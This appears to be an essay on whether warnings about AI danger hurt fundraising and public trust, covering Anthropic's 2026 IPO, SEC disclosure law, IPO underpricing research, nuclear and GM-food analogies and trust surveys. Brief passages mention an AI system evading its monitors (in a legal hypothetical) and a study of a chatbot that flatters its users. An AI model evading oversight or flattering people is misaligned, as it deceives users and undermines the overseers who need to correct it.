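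Anthropic's (2026) final account of its initial public offering put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion. Nearly all of it went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the offering as the largest in history. The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion.

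Tangermann (2026) is more sceptical in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, noting that people had once expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion and that it had lost $42 billion the previous year. He gives several reasons for the weaker mood, including worry about the debt behind data centres, a scandal at Nvidia and the election of politicians who oppose data centres, but fear of extinction is not one of them.

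Anthropic's offering shows that warnings of danger don't always drive investors away. The company told the public that its technology might endanger humanity, then raised more money than any company before it. We can't tell how the warnings affected demand, because nobody can rerun the offering with a shorter list of risks. Anthropic's shares also hadn't traded publicly before, so there are no market prices from before and after the filing to compare. The result may not apply to a founder in Goertzel's position, who had no revenue to show investors, while Anthropic had tens of billions of dollars.

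### Why extinction may not affect a share price

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed to the difficulty investors face in weighing the technology's promise against its peril. Yet an investor could completely believe the warning about the very worst outcome and still pay full price for the shares.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If it does, her Anthropic shares are worthless, but so are her government bonds, her house and any supermarket shares she might have bought instead. She cannot protect herself by choosing a different investment. When she compares Anthropic with the supermarket, she therefore only has to consider the other 90%, and in many of those futures a leading AI company does very well.

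She might still refuse to buy if she thought her money would make the disaster more likely. But $10,000 is about one nine-millionth of what Anthropic raised from the public, so her refusal would change almost nothing. Each investor can reason this way, and together they can fund something they all think is too dangerous. The reasoning applies less well to small projects. In 2010, one donor turning down Goertzel could have decided whether OpenCog got built.

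If an AI system causes a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that costs $200 billion, and governments respond by restricting AI companies, Anthropic's shareholders lose money while the supermarket's may not. Warnings about such disasters should lower Anthropic's share price if investors find the warnings new and credible. A high share price is therefore some evidence that investors do not expect such disasters to ruin Anthropic, but almost no evidence about whether they expect human extinction.

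### What US law requires

Anthropic had to include the dangers. A company that sells shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, which under SEC rules must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that whether a possible event is material depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be. A 1% chance of an incident that wiped out a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion, so even an unlikely catastrophe can be material.

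If a registration statement omits a material fact that the rules require, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue, even if nothing in the document is misleading. Companies face less legal risk for staying silent outside registration statements. The US Supreme Court explained the difference in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about fuel oil. A Macquarie subsidiary stored oil that contained about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to apply by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

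Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC's general rule against misleading statements in the sale of shares. It argued that Macquarie had broken the rule by failing to report a trend that other regulations required it to report. The Court disagreed unanimously. The rule forbids false statements and half-truths, which are accurate as far as they go but leave out something critical. It does not forbid a "pure omission", in which the speaker says nothing on the subject and the silence doesn't make any earlier statement misleading. The SEC can still punish a company for breaking the disclosure regulations, but investors cannot use this rule to sue over silence alone.

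The line between a pure omission and a half-truth is hard to draw for a pitch about AGI. Suppose a founder tells investors that her system will cure diseases and double economic growth, but does not mention that she sees a 10% chance of human extinction. She could argue that her silence was a pure omission, because she described her hopes for the technology and made no claim about its safety. An investor could answer that a promise to cure everyone's diseases is a half-truth if she thinks everyone may be dead. *Macquarie* does not settle which of them is right. But if she also says that her team has the machine under control, while her own tests show it evading its monitors, the test results she left out plainly contradict her.

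Most AGI fundraising has been private, so the law has required less disclosure. Section 11 applies only to registered offerings. If all the buyers are accredited investors, the SEC's term for certain wealthy or professional investors, its rules generally do not prescribe what a company must tell them. Rule 10b-5 does cover private sales, so founders may not lie or tell half-truths, but they can often say nothing. Donations to a nonprofit, such as those to OpenAI in 2015, are not purchases of shares, although laws against fraud still apply. Goertzel could probably have sought his $25 million without mentioning extinction, as long as nothing he said made the omission misleading.

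Private companies sometimes disclose more than they have to. Disclosing a risk makes it harder for investors to complain later that the company told them half the truth. When OpenAI sought money in early 2026, it gave prospective investors a document with a long section on risks, much like the one in a public offering. The risk that attracted attention was its dependence on Microsoft for money and computing. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO* reports that a spokesperson called this a standard legal risk factor.

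OpenAI has not yet filed publicly to sell shares, so outsiders cannot check whether it describes the danger to humanity as Anthropic did. It submitted a confidential draft for a public offering in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready to sell shares in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

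Because of these rules, Anthropic's filing is weaker evidence of candour than its tone suggests. Its lawyers had good reason to include every danger that staff had discussed in public, since leaving one out could have led to a lawsuit. Amodei's warnings in essays and interviews, made years before any law required them, are better evidence of what a company can say about danger and still attract investment.

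### Studies of disclosure and the price of new shares

Economists have studied how disclosure affects many other companies that sold shares for the first time. They usually measure its cost by underpricing, the gap between a company's offer price and its shares' closing price on the first day of trading. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and they closed at about $97, so buyers gained roughly $16 billion in a day. Anthropic could have raised some of that money itself by charging more.

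In 1986, Randolph Beatty and Jay Ritter argued that underpricing increases with uncertainty about what a company is worth. They built on an idea from the economist Kevin Rock. In a simple example of that idea, half of all new companies are worth $12 a share and half are worth $8, but all charge the same price, and only experts can tell which are which. An ordinary investor who orders 100 shares of each kind gets all 100 of the $8 shares, because the experts don't buy them, but only 50 of the $12 shares, because the experts take the rest.

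At a price of $10, this investor gains $100 on the good shares and loses $200 on the bad ones. He breaks even at about $9.33, 7% below the average value. If the companies are worth $14 and $6 instead, the average is still $10, but his break-even price falls to about $8.67 and the discount doubles to 13%. Beatty and Ritter found, as they had predicted, that in real offerings shares in companies that were harder to value tended to rise more on the first day.

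A frightening technology can therefore make fundraising more expensive by making a company harder to value. Telling investors about the danger need not add to that cost. If a prospectus let everyone distinguish good companies from bad ones, the good ones would sell at $12 and the bad ones at $8, and investors would not need a discount. Honest disclosure would help the good companies and hurt the bad ones, so a founder with bad news has a reason to keep quiet.

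In a later study, published in 2010, Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg separated the standard wording in prospectuses, which a company could have copied from earlier filings, from wording specific to the company. They found that prospectuses with more company-specific wording had less underpricing. This fits the idea that useful information, unlike boilerplate, reduces underpricing.

Hanley and Hoberg's 2012 study dealt with lawsuits. A company that fears being sued can disclose more, or it can sell its shares cheaply. A low price offers some protection because buyers who sue under section 11 generally cannot recover more than the offer price, and shares that start cheap are less likely to fall below it. The study found that companies tended to substitute one protection for the other. Strong disclosure was associated with fewer lawsuits of every type examined, while underpricing helped only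 with section 11 suits. Companies that explained their risks well could therefore charge more for their shares.

How a company words its warnings also seems to matter. In 2013, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald reported that newly listed shares rose more on their first day of trading when the prospectus used more uncertain words, such as "may" and "depend". A team led by John Campbell found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors responded to what they wrote. So if companies with long risk sections sell at a larger discount, the cause may be the risks themselves rather than the warnings.

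Anthropic's first-day gain was ordinary. American offerings since 1980 have risen by a little under a fifth on their first day, on average, according to Ritter's figures. Investors do not seem to have demanded a larger discount than usual because of Anthropic's unusual warning, though one offering cannot confirm a theory. None of the studies covers warnings about human extinction, and most of the companies in them were far smaller and less famous than Anthropic. For an unknown startup, a specific account of what could go wrong and what the founders plan to do about it would probably hurt fundraising less than vague warnings.

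### Why earlier AI funding collapsed

AI has lost funding before, in periods researchers call AI winters. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that useful machine translation was not in sight. Most government funding for the subject then ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that no part of AI had produced the major results its researchers had promised, and Britain cut its support for most AI research. The US military's research agency also reduced its spending on AI in the mid-1970s, partly because it was disappointed by work on speech recognition.

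Another collapse came in the late 1980s. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and on special computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain, and cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for the special ones. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent machines its planners had described ten years earlier.

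Some people had warned of danger by then. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a book in 1976 about decisions that people should never hand to computers. But the American committee and Lighthill recommended cuts because they thought AI did not work well enough, not because they thought it was too dangerous.

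The AI winters show that excessive promises can cost a field its funding, which a founder should weigh against the possible cost of mentioning risks. At the AAAI's 1984 conference, when business was booming, McDermott introduced a panel on what he called the "dark ages" of AI. He described deep unease among older researchers, who feared that expectations had risen too high and would end in disaster. The market for specialized AI computers collapsed three years later. The winters don't show how funders would have reacted to a serious campaign about danger, since there wasn't one and few funders expected AI to become powerful.

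## What talk of danger does to public trust

Funders cut AI research in the 1960s and 1970s after they stopped believing researchers' promises. The public can lose trust in researchers too, and both sides of the argument about warnings cite this risk. Those who favour speaking early say that if the field keeps quiet about a danger, the public will not forgive it once the harm arrives. Those who think warnings do harm reply that alarm turns the public against a useful technology before it has hurt anyone. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Sacks complaining that the heads of AI companies are "scaring the bejeezus out of the public".

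### Trust in AI, its makers and those who warn

Suppose an engineer warns a town that the dam above it may fail. Residents who believe her will trust the dam less and the engineer more. Their opinion of the dam's owner will depend on whether she works for the owner and whether the owner repairs the dam. Similarly, someone who hears Amodei say that AI could destroy humanity might come to fear AI, believe Amodei is honest and still distrust Anthropic for building it.

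If AI is dangerous, the public should trust it less. A loss of trust therefore counts against a warning only if people end up trusting AI less than it deserves.

Surveys can miss these differences. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI companies by averaging the answers to three questions. One asks how far people trust the companies in general, another whether they trust the makers of large language models to "put safety over profits", and the third whether an AI's creators can "control all current and future versions of the AI". For the last two, "no" scores 1, "not sure" scores 4 and "yes" scores 7. If a company admits that it might lose control of its AI, a listener could move from "not sure" to "yes" on safety and from "not sure" to "no" on control. The two changes would cancel out in her average, even though she now thinks the company more honest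 and less capable.

People can trust a technology and still see its risks. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a Chinese survey, found that people more inclined to trust automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks in AI. The affect heuristic would predict that they see fewer risks.

### Did accidents stop nuclear power?

Russell uses nuclear power to argue that ignoring risks can destroy an industry's future. He says the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 severely limited the industry's growth. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990, and several other European countries later announced plans to do the same.

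Much of the fall in new reactors began before the accidents. Reactors take years to build, so most of those that opened in the mid-1980s were ordered in the 1970s. Construction starts worldwide peaked in 1976. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, the years just before the Three Mile Island accident.

Utilities had financial reasons to build fewer reactors. Until the 1973 oil crisis, American demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year, enough to double in ten years. Growth then fell to about 3% a year, so utilities needed far fewer new power stations. Interest rates also rose, and American reactors finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much, after inflation, as those finished in the early 1970s. France kept building after Three Mile Island and slowed down largely because nuclear power already supplied about three-quarters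 of its electricity.

The accidents still mattered. After Three Mile Island, American regulators demanded changes to reactors already under construction, and the delays added to the cost. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl. In 2011 the German government decided to close its reactors by 2022, though it had extended their lives only months before Fukushima. Decisions like these are better evidence for Russell's argument than his figure of one-tenth, which combines the effects of the accidents with those of costs and demand.

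### Whether franker talk would have helped

The American nuclear industry was fairly frank at the start. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would not cover losses on that scale, so Congress limited the companies' liability the same year. The rush of reactor orders came afterwards. The frightening estimate evidently did not prevent the investment, although the government had to take over part of the risk.

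The Commission was less frank later. In the mid-1960s its experts updated the study for bigger reactors and got worse figures, which the Commission kept from the public until 1973. Critics treated this as proof that the Commission could not be trusted, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. Congress had another reason too, since many people had long objected to one agency being both promoter and regulator. But the concealment gave opponents a better argument than the figures alone would have.

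More candour might not have kept the nuclear industry growing, because utilities would still have faced high interest rates and weak demand. If a government had warned the public clearly about meltdowns in 1957, people might have forgiven Three Mile Island, or they might have refused to have reactors nearby from the start.

Openness could have done more at Chernobyl by preventing the accident. The operators did not know that pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly increase the reactor's power, although Soviet specialists had observed the effect at another plant in 1983. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it wrong to draw attention to AI risks because advanced societies have a culture of safety. Russell replies that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. However, the Chernobyl operators needed a technical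 warning about their own reactor, and a general warning on television about nuclear power would not have helped them.

Nuclear power also differs from AI in how much experts and the public disagree about the risk. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, notes that the public used to rank the risk of a nuclear disaster much higher than experts did. For AI, he cites a study in which 912 college graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 2%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Nuclear engineers could say that a frightened public had misunderstood the evidence, but AI companies cannot easily say this when their own experts are just as worried.

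### Nanotechnology and genetically modified food

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a closer parallel to early AGI research. It too was a young field seeking money while some of its best-known supporters talked about the end of the world. The engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* promised enormous benefits and warned that tiny self-copying machines might consume all life on Earth. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up such research.

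Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted nanotechnology, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler in a published exchange in 2003. Yet US government spending on nanotechnology rose from under $500 million in 2001 to almost $2 billion in 2010. In 2009 Terre Satterfield and colleagues pooled 22 surveys and found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by about three to one, though more than 40% were unsure.

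The warnings about nanotechnology did not ruin the field, but they had little chance to, because few people had heard them and companies used the technology for products such as sunscreen rather than for machines that copied themselves. AGI was similarly obscure around 2005, but the case is a poorer guide to 2026, when most people have encountered AI and seen some of its harms.

Genetically modified food shows that a technology can lose public support after it reaches the shops. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling paste made from modified tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and charged less than for ordinary paste, and it sold well. Later that year, American soya reached Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained modified soya. The British government had also just admitted, after years of reassurance, that "mad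 cow disease" had probably spread to people. Trust in official statements about food collapsed, campaigns against modified food grew, and by 1999 the supermarkets had withdrawn the tomato paste.

The paste's makers had been open and still lost their market, partly because of what others had done. An AI company that talks honestly about risk could likewise suffer if a rival causes a disaster. But the public does not always punish silence. American shops sold genetically modified food for two decades, mostly without labels, and never faced a backlash as large as Europe's.

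### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

A founder who talks honestly about AGI has to admit not knowing how dangerous it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in the speaker.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and some also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on scales from 1 to 7.

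| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a verbal caution | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers. The verbal caution reduced trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. Across the four online experiments, a range had almost no effect on trust in the source, while a verbal caution had a small negative effect. The result for ranges held even when the range was very wide. In one experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the number and the officials about as much as people who saw no range.

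The last experiment ran on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range did not reduce readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

These results suggest that a company could state its uncertainty in numbers without losing much trust. Legg did so when he put the chance of AI ending very badly at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", which is a better format than the "could" in Anthropic's filing. But the experiments were about official statistics, which people do not generally fear, and the officials had not caused the unemployment they were counting. A company that admits its own product might kill people gives the public a reason for anger as well as doubt.

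### Experiments with warnings about AI

Most experiments on AI warnings use labels on chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a system that tended to flatter its users. A label identifying the system only as AI made no detectable difference. A label disclosing the flattery reduced people's trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and in its morals by 0.18, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. The labels had little effect on how far the advice swayed people.

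Vague warnings may also raise trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that some of its 52 participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and self-aware, and trusted it more. The study is small, but it suggests how warnings could work as advertising, as critics of AI companies suspect they do.

More detailed warnings can lower trust without making people better at judging when to trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who were told about the risks of asking chatbots for health information trusted the chatbots less afterwards, but were no more confident about deciding when to rely on them. One participant concluded that AI could not be trusted. Another said that the AI in the examples gave much worse answers than any AI they had used, and a third guessed that paying $20 a month for ChatGPT explained the difference. Similarly, people who hear a founder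 warn about AGI may learn that it is dangerous without learning which companies or safeguards deserve support.

Distrust can spread from a technology to the institution that uses it. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read about the benefits of using AI for routine government work trusted the government somewhat more than people who read about human officials doing it. People who read about the risks trusted the government less, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of them wanted less AI in government. Because the researchers described the risks, not the government, the experiment cannot show whether a government would gain anything by admitting them first.

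The evidence on AI companies has the same gap. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives people the same warning from an AI company, from an outside scientist and from no one, and then measures their trust in the company. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less as a result. These results suggest that honesty does not always build trust, but admitting to using AI is very different from admitting that one's product is dangerous.

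The closest test is a set of focus groups run by the American research firm Engagious in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to scripts about AI risk and turned dials to show their reactions. The first script, in July, cited the fears of Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced those fears with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

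Focus groups are small, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so it cannot be sure how much difference mentioning the attack made. But the result suggests that people believe a warning more readily when it describes something that has happened than when it relies on an executive's word. Researchers in 2005 had no such incident to describe. Participants also rejected much of a rival script about the wonders AI would bring to health, food and the economy, so leaving out the risks would not have persuaded them either.

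Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that headlines about extinction distract people from present harms. In the second of their three experiments, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest, with 4,800 people, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The researchers also measured feelings towards AI and support for regulating it in the second experiment. These matter more for public trust, but the article reports only on capability, likelihood and impact.

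### What the polls can and cannot show

Americans are wary of AI. Pew asks them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, according to The Manila Times (2026), and was still about half in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). In an NBC News survey of 1,000 voters, 26% viewed AI positively.

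Polls on the companies use different questions. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) asks whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing", with answers from "A lot" to "Not at all". Gallup asks how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and 31% of Americans said "some" or "a lot" in 2025, up from 21% in 2023. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI then cooled after two years of improvement, and that young adults have become more sceptical of how businesses use it.

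Few people want the industry to supervise itself. When Just Capital (2026) asked 1,000 American adults in August who should oversee AI, 18% chose an industry coalition, 11% chose an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress, and 20% were not sure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country survey, found that people who saw high risks in AI were more likely to support regulation. Trust in technology companies was much less closely linked to that support. A warning could therefore increase support for regulation even among people who trust the company that gave it.

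None of these polls can show that warnings caused the attitudes. Between Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, schools began to worry about cheating, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. The surveys cannot separate the effects of these events. People who already distrust AI may also pay more attention to warnings. Since 2023, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed near half while company heads have continued to issue warnings. If warnings were the main cause of concern, that share would probably have risen, although the people most easily alarmed may have been alarmed already.

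Comparing companies might help show whether warnings reduce trust in the company that gives them. The *Financial Times* counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in what Anthropic and OpenAI, including their chief executives, had published in 2026. It found five per 1,000 words from Anthropic and 0.6 from OpenAI (Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026)). If warnings do reduce trust, Anthropic should have lost more of it than OpenAI. But trust could also differ because the companies have different products and many more people have used ChatGPT than Claude. A fair test would need to follow the same people before and after they hear the warnings.

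Anthropic's warnings may have hurt the company because people believed them. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using its newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's repeated talk of danger. If those technologists are right, the government believed Anthropic's description of the risk but did not trust the company to manage access.

Amodei denies that warnings like his are the main reason the public dislikes AI. He calls the dislike a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades (Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He thinks an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would seem deceptive to people, and that only curing cancer would persuade them. Until then, he argues, honesty about risk is no worse for trust than ignoring it and may be better. The focus groups'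 reaction to promises of miracles fits his claim about advertising. His claim about honesty remains a guess, and he has an interest in believing it because he has already given the warnings.

Fortune (2026) argues that airlines learned it is worse to name a fear about yourself than to say nothing. It says Amodei's warnings reassured engineers, business customers and investors, who saw them as a sign of diligence, but may lead other audiences to associate his company with the danger. Airlines do avoid mentioning crashes in their advertisements, but government investigators examine serious crashes and publish what went wrong, so passengers do not depend on the airlines for the truth. AI companies have no equally established system, so one that copied only the advertisements would be asking for much more trust than an airline does.

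### What company heads say in private

Public statements can also damage trust if they turn out to differ from private ones. In 2026 Russell told an Indian news channel that almost all the leading AI chief executives had admitted that AI poses an enormous risk to humanity. He said some had told him privately that they wished they could stop, but only Amodei had said so in public. According to Russell, one had said the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate AI (NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*).

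Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the remark or ask what he or she meant. Several heads of these companies had publicly acknowledged the danger by signing the 2023 statement on extinction. But by Russell's account, they think the situation is worse than they say in public. A voter who reads that extinction deserves attention alongside pandemics and nuclear war would not guess that a signatory might privately hope for a disaster to force governments to act.

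Executives have a reason to avoid talking about danger. Several told Axios privately that they feared hostility strong enough to produce a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Public positions can also shift. Altman warned about extinction in 2015, but in 2026 he dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fear-based marketing". He may still see the same danger and have changed only how he talks about it, but listeners cannot easily tell.

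Tobacco companies show what can happen when such a gap becomes public. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recounts that their executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. In the 1990s, internal documents revealed how much the companies had known. In 1998 the largest ones agreed to pay 46 American states about $206 billion over 25 years. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies act very differently, flooding the public with talk of future risks, which he thinks serves their interests. But a company can talk a lot about risk in general and still conceal what its leaders believe about its own products.

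Private statements often become public. Altman's 2015 email to Musk emerged in a lawsuit, and employees can resign and talk. Suppose 50% of the public would trust a company that states its fears, and 60% would trust one that stays quiet about them, falling to 20% if the fears leak. Silence then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of a leak is below 25%. These figures are invented, and they leave out accidents. An accident could ruin trust in the open company too, because people would want to know why it carried on after seeing the danger.
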